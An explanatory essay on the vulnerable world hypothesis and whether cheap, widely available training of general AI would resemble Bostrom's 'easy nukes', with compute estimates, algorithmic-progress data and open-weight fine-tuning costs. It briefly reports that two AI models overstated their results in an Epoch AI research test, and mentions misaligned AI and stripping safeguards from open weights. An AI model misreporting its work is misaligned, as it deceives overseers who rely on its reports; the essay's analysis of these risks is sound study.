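# General AI that anyone can train and the vulnerable world hypothesis

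## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) is the conjecture that some level of technology would almost certainly ruin civilization unless policing or global governance became far stronger than they have ever been. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, set it out in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). His main illustration is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Other writers have since applied the idea to artificial intelligence, in particular to the possibility that many people could one day use shop-bought hardware to train a machine as capable as a person. The hypothesis is narrower than its name suggests, and whether such a machine would be like the home-made bomb depends partly on exactly what it claims.

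### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea, discovery or device. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Most of those drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, and Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that people have been especially careful. The closest historical cases he finds involve technology that another civilization invented. European advances in ocean travel and warfare were something like a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia.

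Bostrom uses "technology" broadly enough that a scientific idea, an ideology or a way of organizing people could also be a black ball. He also admits that the urn is a crude model. Inventors often have some clue to a ball's color before they pull it out. Some balls are connected, so pulling one out brings others with it. Many hands are in the urn at once, all hoping for "gold and glory, and citations".

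The most obvious kind of black ball would make enormous destruction easy, and Bostrom's example is a cheap way to cause a nuclear explosion. He begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who read in the newspaper on 12 September 1933 that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in the right way, would have been enough instead, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

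Szilard must now keep the discovery secret, but other physicists will sooner or later have the same idea, so he needs to persuade those most likely to have it to stop publishing anything that leads towards it. Few will stop unless he tells them why, but telling them spreads the secret. Meanwhile, physics keeps advancing, and eventually any inventive science student could have the insight that took a genius in 1933.

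Bostrom then supposes that Szilard gets all the help he could hope for. Einstein backs him, as he did in reality, and President Roosevelt agrees to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without revealing the secret. University departments close, and groups of idle physicists wonder what the danger could be. Some work it out, and some of those want to impress their colleagues. Somebody who opposes the ban publishes the method on principle. Even if nothing leaks in the United States, scientists in other countries discover the method independently.

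Controlling the materials would work no better. A government could confiscate batteries and ban the making of glass, but shards of glass would remain scattered across the landscape for decades, and civilization needs metal. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, nihilists, extortionists and curious people destroy many cities. The survivors give up electricity and glass, and the authorities enforce the rules with informers, house raids and execution on the spot. In the pessimistic version, order breaks down completely, and the fighting stops only when society is too poor to build another bomb. Even then, the knowledge of how to build one would survive, and people could use it again when they relearned how to make glass and generate electricity.

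Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no group other than a state is believed to have had one. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) gives some reasons not to assume that nature was always unlikely to allow a bomb made of glass and a battery. He calculates that if electricity could be converted efficiently into nuclear explosive energy, a kiloton of yield would cost on the order of $50,000 at wholesale prices. The barrier is the fissile material rather than the cost of energy, and nobody could have known about this barrier before the relevant physics existed. Expertise in neighboring fields did not help much either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off.

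Nielsen also considers the counterargument that if some simple arrangement of matter were catastrophic, it would already have come about by chance and nobody would be here to discuss it. He thinks this has some force, but chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, even over billions of years, whereas a person who understands the underlying science can go straight to the dangerous ones. The absence so far of a recipe like easy nukes is therefore weak evidence about what a more advanced science will find, though this doesn't make such a recipe probable.

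### What the hypothesis asserts

In its exact form, the VWH is a conditional. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". The last phrase is Bostrom's name for the kind of world order that exists now, and he defines it by three features:

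- Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, least of all where vital national security interests are involved.
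- Diverse motivations. There are very many actors, with a wide and recognizably human range of motives. A lot of them act largely out of self-interest. A few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

A society can have laws and still be "semi-anarchic". Well-run states try hard to prevent murder, and murders still happen. A society can live with that degree of anarchy because a murderer can usually kill only a few people. Bostrom worries about what would follow if the same individuals had vastly more destructive power.

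"Devastation" has a definition too. It covers any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for more than a decade. With about eight billion people alive, the first threshold comes to roughly 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. As for the second, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. So the bar is far above anything in modern history, but it is also well short of human extinction. Bostrom put it there because he wanted to know when a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in the world order, and he thought that something short of extinction would do. (He mentions a stronger version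 of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, and sets it aside.)

Someone who accepts the VWH is therefore committed to thinking that technological development will stop, the world order will change a great deal, or devastation will become extremely likely. They can accept it without thinking that civilization is doomed.

### Four types of vulnerability

A world can be vulnerable for quite different reasons, and Bostrom sorts them into four types.

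The "easy nukes" scenario is the model for a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. No single bomb-maker in the scenario could bring down civilization, but hundreds could if each destroyed one city, even for private reasons and without a common plan. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this residual, which no punishment would deter. In a world of eight billion, that is more than eight thousand people. A technology that does more harm per use could be harder to use than the scenario's glass-and-battery bomb and still create a Type-1 vulnerability.

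In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few strong actors, usually states, hold the destructive power and face incentives to use it. The example is "safe first strike". From about the mid-1960s, each of the Cold War superpowers could count on being able to hit back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. If a new technology had made submarines easy to track, and missile launches were very hard to detect, the side that struck first would have destroyed the other and come through relatively unscathed, or might have believed it would. Mutual fear could then have started a war that neither government wanted, even if no one involved had unusual motives.

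Type-2b vulnerabilities also arise from ordinary incentives, but the harm comes from a very large number of actors, each doing slight damage that adds up. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", a world in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. No single driver or factory makes much difference, and everyone has a reason to keep emitting. Bostrom guesses that even a private gain worth less than 1 per cent of annual income might induce half the world's population to take part in something ruinous, citing as support how little most people give to global charity.

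In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology causes devastation by accident. It carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated people would use it because they believe its benefits outweigh its harms. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that sets off a process converting ordinary matter, and eventually the whole planet, into an exotic form called strange matter. According to published analyses, the chance of this is negligible, but such analyses can have hidden flaws. Scientists calculated that the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

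Type-0 and Type-2a are easy to confuse, since in both cases nobody may have intended any harm. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but had tested the bomb anyway for fear that Germany would get there first. A disaster would have been an accident in the everyday sense, but Bostrom would count it as Type-2a, because rivalry led them to take a risk that they would otherwise have put off.

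### How a vulnerability ends

Vulnerabilities can open and close. In the easy-nukes story, the vulnerability opens when somebody discovers the method. It closes if protection becomes good and cheap enough to keep nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if technology regresses so far that nobody can produce an explosion. If neither happens, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suspects that adequate technological protection against nuclear weapons may be impossible.

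The world can also become safe while the vulnerability is still open. Bostrom calls this stabilization: the dangerous technology still exists and still works, but the world order has changed enough that it does not lead to catastrophe. He lists four possible routes:

1. Restrict technological development, either in general or in particularly dangerous directions.
2. Change the distribution of human motives, so that fewer actors want to do the destructive thing.
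3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing, which at the extreme could mean a camera around every neck.
4. Establish effective global governance, able to make states cooperate even when their security interests tell them not to.

Bostrom thinks restricting technology and changing people's motives hold only limited promise. He believes a general ability to stabilize the world, rather than protection against one particular danger, would require both strong policing and strong global governance.

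Bostrom says that the VWH gives a reason to favor greater capacities for surveillance and world government, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Readers sometimes take his argument as a call for a surveillance state or a world government, but he does not judge whether either would be desirable all things considered. He says almost nothing about the case against such capacities, and warns that his silence does not mean the case is weak. He also leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, saying only that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

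That position is modest, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish much more. Nielsen points out that the VWH cannot be tested in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever develop. He contrasts it with a rough converse, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that even under the current world order, it is extremely unlikely that any capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He believes most people who work in science and technology assume something like this without having argued for it, and says he did so himself for most of his life. He also notes that a technology's destructiveness depends on its surroundings. Fire, for example, is much less dangerous in a city with fire engines, building codes and flame-retardant materials. So one cannot tell whether a technology is a black ball by examining it alone.

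### Where AI comes in

AI plays a fairly small part in the 2019 paper. In a note, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a possible real-world Type-2a case, in which a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless. He also lists AI, along with biological weapons, swarms of killer drones and atomically precise manufacturing, as a possible source of a future "safe first strike". AI is also part of the remedy, because automatic analysis of video and sound would make it affordable to monitor everybody all the time. He does not discuss ordinary people training a general AI for themselves. That later application of the hypothesis needs a few terms of its own.

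General AI is an AI system that can learn and carry out, without human help, almost any intellectual task that a capable person can. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes a more demanding test of whether a system could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, all without human intervention.

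Today's leading AI models are neural networks, large webs of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are numbers called weights, and they determine how the model responds to a user's input. During training, a computer runs the network on an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's performance.

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic needed to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, so even a slow computer can complete a large training run if it has long enough. The research group Epoch AI gives about 5×10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known training run, and estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A single machine performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would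 need roughly 160,000 years to finish that run. Developers instead use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and according to Bengio and colleagues, developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Using a model that somebody else has trained takes far less than training one. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can then download these open-weight models, run them and alter them, which can include removing their safeguards. Bengio and colleagues stress that such a release is irreversible. Even if a website takes its copy down, nobody can recall the copies that people have already saved.

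General AI could end up in many hands in two ways. One organization could train it at great expense and then release the weights or have them stolen, or training could become so cheap that many people do it themselves. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open source LLMs may prove Bostrom's vulnerable world*, likens the open release of powerful language models to easy nukes. The comparison fits cheap training better. Someone who downloads weights gets a finished product, usually without the code and data used to make it, and the original developer could have chosen not to release it. If training is cheap, there is no such developer. As in Szilard's story, there is a method, and anyone who learns it can start from nothing.

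Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020) presents an early version of this argument. Bergal describes scenarios in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe one. These scenarios seemed most likely if safe systems are considerably harder to build than unsafe ones, if progress depends more on software than on computing power, if the computing power available to individuals grows quickly, and if organizations are bad at keeping their software secret. Bergal also considered the possibility that somebody builds safe AGI first, but it cannot protect people against the unsafe systems that soon follow. The note is short and tentative, and Bergal was unsure whether these scenarios were distinct enough to need separate attention. They already differ from easy nukes in one way. A home-made bomb is dangerous because somebody wants to set it off, but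 an AI system might also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers never intended, and could then do harm even if everyone who built it meant well.

Byrnes gives the most extreme version. He guesses that about one consumer gaming graphics card will be enough to train a general AI from scratch and to run it at human speed. Once the method is known, he expects tens of thousands of actors around the world to be able to train a superintelligence. He expects general AI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, not from giving today's language models more computing power, and he says this puts him at odds with probably more than 95 per cent of the people who work on AI safety and governance. If he is right about the hardware, graphics cards are like the glass and the batteries in Bostrom's story, because people already have them at home and lack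 only the knowledge of how to use them this way.

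## How little computing power might be enough to train a general AI

The comparison with easy nukes depends mostly on Byrnes's guess about the graphics card. If training a general AI took a data center, only a few organizations could do it, and governments would know where they are. Byrnes starts from the human brain, the only known system that can do everything people would ask of a general AI. A brain learns for about twenty years before it can do skilled adult work, so multiplying its speed in FLOP per second by the number of seconds in twenty years gives an estimate of how much computation the learning takes.

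### From synapses to a graphics card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes (2023) first estimates the hardware needed to run a general AI that has already been trained. The AI must do original science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann did, and at human speed. Byrnes assumes that engineers have had about three years to improve the algorithm since the method became widely known. Under these assumptions, he puts the chance at 75 per cent that a gaming PC with one Nvidia RTX 4090, then the company's top gaming card, would be enough. He is 85 per cent confident that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at one-fifth of human speed or better.

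The arithmetic adapts a report by Joe Carlsmith on the computing power of the brain. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith multiplied 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and allowed between 1 and 100 FLOP for what happens each time a spike crosses a synapse. The extremes of those ranges give anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Byrnes narrows them. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess, and traces the higher number partly to an unexplained figure in a talk. He settles on 1 FLOP per spike because, on one account he finds plausible, much of what a neuron does with its inputs is "just some ANDs and ORs". So:

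10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

He takes the top of that range as his upper bound. An RTX 4090 performs 8.3×10¹³ FLOP per second, which is close enough for an estimate this rough.

Byrnes calls the bound very conservative because it is roughly the computing power needed to imitate neurons, which somebody who understood the brain's algorithm would not need to do. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers orders of magnitude faster directly than by simulating, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator multiplying them. For this reason he would divide the brain estimate by perhaps another 100, though he admits that he offers no justification for that number. The reduction matters a great deal to whether a card can train a general AI, though little to whether it can run one.

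Other people's estimates vary widely. Byrnes uses the lowest values in Carlsmith's ranges for synapses and for FLOP per spike. With the highest values in all three of Carlsmith's ranges, it would take about 1,200 of these cards to match one brain. When Byrnes wrote, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per second, or about 3,600 cards, for a standard of human parity that he considers much easier to meet. By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, has said he wouldn't be surprised if a home computer from 1995 were enough after a century or a millennium of work on the algorithms. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has pointed out that superhuman chess takes a smaller brain than an insect's. Human brains are better suited to science than to chess, but nobody knows by how much.

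The card must also store the system's knowledge. Byrnes first argued that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes. He supposed that at least a tenth of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, mainly stores the kind of general knowledge found in a 2022 language model, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold at most ten times as much. A person who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate a similar total. That is one bit for every thousand synapses, which surprised Byrnes. The card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all 10 gigabytes about a hundred times a second.

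In June 2024 Byrnes added a correction. A reader had reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who supposedly memorized 9,000 or more books almost word for word, along with phone books, which are hard to compress. Byrnes now felt comfortable only with a ceiling of 100 gigabytes. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so a system at that ceiling would need five cards. He had also not carefully distinguished what a brain has usefully stored from the room it needs while learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of ideas about the world, nearly all of them wrong, until the evidence shows which to keep, so memory is a bigger problem for training than for running. Byrnes kept his figures of 75 and 85 per cent, but they apply to running a system rather than training one.

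### Twenty years of learning

A newborn takes about twenty years to become a competent engineer, so Byrnes estimates that training takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of work. Holden Karnofsky, apparently extrapolating from language models, has put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million". Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. Some people, including the researcher Carl Shulman, argue that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years, but no early human could live that long. Byrnes thinks this explains part of the gap but doubts that it explains most of it.

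The ratio affects training compute more than anything in the synapse calculation. Twenty years is 6.3×10⁸ seconds, so a brain-like algorithm running at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would use about 6×10²² FLOP in training. That is about one eight-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and far below the thresholds that define the largest models in existing laws. With a ratio of 300 million, the same algorithm on the same card would need about 10³⁰ FLOP to train, about 2,000 times as much as Grok 4. The table shows how long each total would take on RTX 4090s running continuously at full speed.

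| Assumption | Total FLOP | One card | 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years at 10¹² FLOP per second | 6×10²⁰ | 88 days | 2 hours |
| One-thousandth of GPT-4's training compute | 2×10²² | 8 years | 3 days |
| 20 years at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 6×10²² | 24 years | 9 days |
| Grok 4's training compute | 5×10²⁶ | 190,000 years | 190 years |
| Karnofsky's ratio at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 10³⁰ | 400 million years | 400,000 years |

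Real training runs never reach full speed, and gaming cards are slow at exchanging data with one another, so the actual times would be longer. At 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, training a general AI on one card is impractical because the run would take longer than the card would last. It becomes practical at about 10¹² FLOP per second, which requires the 100-fold reduction that Byrnes did not justify. The claim about a thousand cards does not depend on that reduction, which is the weakest of his numbers.

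The second row of the table comes from *Foom & Doom 1*, in which Byrnes guesses that the new kind of AI would need a thousand times less training compute than the language models of 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. He says that training on a single consumer card might take "many months", which is much less than eight years. That would require either a smaller run or the faster, less precise arithmetic that these cards can also do. He expects that researchers would instead use about ten H100s, Nvidia's data-center chips, and finish in perhaps a couple of weeks. Ten H100s are inexpensive by the standards of AI research and practically impossible to track.

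One commenter on the essay put the 2025 price of 3×10²³ FLOP at roughly $200,000 and expected it to fall to $30,000 within five years. At the 2025 price, the worked example's total of about 6×10²² FLOP would cost around $40,000. Many small firms and some individuals could pay that.

### Whether there is such an algorithm to find

Byrnes's main evidence that a method needing much less computing power exists is the cortex. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units that run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random settings. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what each layer of a unit does, and no simulation based on them does anything impressive. But the design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and people with essentially the same brains as their ancestors on the savannah invented farming, computers and rockets. He thinks somebody will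 work out the algorithm, or reinvent it, in "probably 5 to 25 years".

Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier, which is a reason to doubt that such a valuable method remains undiscovered. He offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Statisticians were confused about how to infer cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

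He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize. People proved it with AI in November 2026. This arguably strengthens his original point, since the problem did turn out to have a solution after 167 years. But it weakens another of his predictions, that language models would remain research aids comparable to a search engine or a programming library while humans found the new paradigm.

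Byrnes had refined this view in early 2026, some months before the proof, and no longer said that language models would reach a plateau. He said that they draw mainly on things people have already written, and that they could not invent a concept, hold on to it and build on it for months, as mathematicians do. They might well come up with a single new idea if everything they needed for it already existed. One proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, is compatible with that. But it is now much less clear where the limit lies, and his account of who will find the algorithm looks doubtful. If AI can settle questions that mathematicians could not settle for more than a century, it may also find a better way to learn. If capable systems search hard for years without finding one, that would be some evidence that a better way is not easy to find.

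AI models have so far been poor at inventing learning methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported asking two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), which draws on two case studies, likewise finds that agents make progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify. Mathematical proofs fit that description, but a new learning algorithm is harder to judge because it may look unremarkable until somebody gives it a long training run.

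Critics also point out that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. These alternatives, such as Mamba and RWKV, match the transformer but do not clearly beat it. Perhaps they all face the same bottleneck, and most of the gains come from scale whatever the design. Another reader of Byrnes's essay replied that the bottleneck might come from the approach all these designs share. That seems right, but it supports Byrnes only to a limited extent. The comparison shows that methods similar to current ones do not offer large savings in computing power, but it does not show whether very different methods would.

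Another worry is that evolution may have done much of the training in advance, in which case twenty years of childhood is only the last stage of training that took hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks evolution mostly supplied a network layout and some well-chosen settings, which a small team could find by trial and error. He is right that a genome has little room for knowledge. But finding even a short list of settings can take a lot of computing power, and his belief that it wouldn't in this case is based on his opinion about neuroscience rather than on measurement.

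*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) makes a related argument about the common claim that people learn to drive in thirty hours while machines need vastly more. Those thirty hours come after about two decades of other learning. This answers the claim about driving well, but it does not affect the worked example, which already counts all twenty years. A more relevant point from the discussion of that post is that people are less impressive learners in tasks designed so that their prior expectations don't help. If many of those expectations are inborn, a machine starting from nothing would need more than one lifetime's worth of computation.

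Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, thinks that training would take about 1,000 GPUs rather than one, because of memory. He suspects that if the brain's knowledge really compresses as far as Byrnes supposes, using it in compressed form would take far more computation. Byrnes answered with a rough comparison: GPT-3 uses about 3×10¹¹ FLOP to process one piece of text in training, and a tenth of the cortex would use about ten times that in a third of a second of thinking. So the brain's heavy use of synapses does not seem to let it do unusually much with each operation. Byrnes still lowered his probabilities a little. The dispute matters less for the comparison with easy nukes than one might expect, because a small firm could still afford 1,000 GPUs. In 2023 Byrnes noted that eight linked A100s, an earlier data-center chip, rented for under $10 an hour. At about that price, a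 thousand of them for nine days would cost about $270,000.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that people will first have a crude version of any new method, perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and will make it work by running it on very large clusters. They may also combine it with language models. He expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. He cites Go as a precedent, estimating that moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times more compute. Byrnes had already partly answered this in 2023. He argued that people tinker far more on small machines than on giant ones, so a university group could find a method that scales very differently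 and get it working on whatever hardware it had. Neither of them rules out that training with little computing power will eventually be possible. If Greenblatt is right, though, a few organizations would already have powerful systems of the same kind by then.

The first doubt Byrnes lists is that researchers may miss some principle the brain uses to save computation, and make up for it with scale. He describes language-model companies as doing something similar now. His estimate is therefore of how much computing power general AI could need once somebody understands it well. The first general AI might need vastly more, and the more efficient version might take a long time to follow.

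### How fast training is getting cheaper

Training could also come to require little compute without a new paradigm, if enough ordinary improvements accumulate. Researchers measure these improvements by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates ranging from a factor of about 1.1 per year to a factor of 300. Its best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess covers all stages of training and includes gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

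MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates even faster progress, between 16 and 60 times a year from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, researches the dangers of advanced AI.) The figure measures how quickly later models reach a capability that an earlier model already had. One reader objected that the result depends heavily on models like Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Comparing later models with inefficient ones makes progress look faster. Catch-up progress is still the relevant measure for the spread of AI, however, because latecomers need only match a capability that already exists.

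Byrnes gives a much lower estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Apart from the transformer itself and the right settings for it, he estimates, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. He argues that the rest of the apparent gain came from data, hardware and engineering. To check this, he used nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open training project, which matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes tentatively divides this 600-fold drop into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for data. A commenter replied that he leaves too much out, because the later stages of training, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers, also let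 a small model match a larger one. Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models, so the split is best treated as an informed guess.

The time needed to reach the worked example's 6×10²² FLOP depends heavily on which of these rates is right. Suppose a training run as large as Grok 4's could produce a general AI, though Grok 4 itself is not one. The compute required would then have to fall about 8,000-fold. At 10 times a year that would take about four years, at 50 times a little over two, and at 2 times thirteen. At Byrnes's 30 per cent it would take thirty-four, though falling hardware prices would help in the meantime. The existing data are too limited to narrow this range much. The calculation also assumes that small runs benefit as much as large ones.

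By a well-known estimate, language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations account for that gain. They replaced individual improvements in a small modern transformer with their older equivalents and measured how much extra compute the model then needed. Most of the improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the move to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, increased it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate gains.

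Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extrapolating to 1.3×10²² FLOP, which they take as the training compute of a notable model in 2023, they estimate that algorithms have become about 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. The move to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for a factor of 3.7. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain from algorithms might be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over ten years. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute much more than those with little.

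This finding limits what a hobbyist can do in an evening much more than what a small firm can do with a rented cluster. An RTX 4090 can finish one of the paper's small runs, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, in two minutes. The worked example uses 6×10²² FLOP, nearly five times the paper's 2023 budget, and at that scale most of the gains the paper describes would be available. However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and at under 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the headline figures depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

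Some more recent innovations also help mainly in large training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took almost 31 million hours, on more powerful chips. DeepSeek-V3 gained most from techniques that work best in large runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* takes this pattern as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress.

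A good part of the measured gain also depends on somebody else having trained a larger model first. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the outputs of a big one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute. Distillation makes AI cheaper for many people, but they cannot use it to get a general AI until somebody else has trained one.

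Byrnes thinks the slow progress since 2018 supports his theory. He takes it to mean that once people have a working approach, they soon get close to its limits, so a new paradigm would also become efficient quickly. He may be right, but the same evidence implies that improving the learning algorithms of today's language models will not, for a long time, make it possible to train general AI on the hardware he has in mind. His forecast that training will need little computing power therefore depends almost entirely on a discovery that nobody has made.

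### Starting from downloaded weights

Byrnes thinks the choice between 20 and several hundred million may not matter much in practice, because people who can download a general AI don't need to train one from scratch. Even if only a few closely watched organizations could train general AI, he expects the weights to end up on the dark web sooner or later. People could then fine-tune them, which means continuing the training briefly on a small set of chosen examples. He thinks fine-tuning carries similar risks to training from scratch and takes far less compute.

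Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the leading open-weight model at the end of 2026, gives an idea of how much less. It has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only about 104 billion at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per active weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand books, would take about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP. A single RTX 4090 could do that much arithmetic in nine days.

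A gaming PC could not hold Kimi K3.1 Pro, however. The model's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重* (问舟, 2026), a news report for the Chinese technology site IT之家. Storing even the compressed version in graphics memory would take 59 RTX 4090s, and fine-tuning needs additional room. Anyone who wanted to alter the model would have to rent a server or a small cluster, which many companies and university departments can afford. So the most capable open models already fit on modest hardware if that includes a rented cluster, but not on gaming PCs.

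Models like this are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on an index that combines many tests. The gap is larger for some abilities, such as cybersecurity, where a October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind.

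The choice of test affects these numbers. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. All of these studies compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can use, so they miss any stronger systems that companies keep to themselves. Even allowing for that, the lag is short compared with the time it usually takes to pass a law.

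In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer GPU matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less. Companies trained these small models with far more computing power than any household has, often with the help of larger models. If the pattern held, then about a year after a company spent billions of dollars training a general AI, ordinary PCs could run an equally capable model, whether or not Byrnes's algorithm exists. This extrapolates from benchmark scores and assumes that companies able to train such models keep giving them away.

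## How widely held general AI could lead to mass destruction

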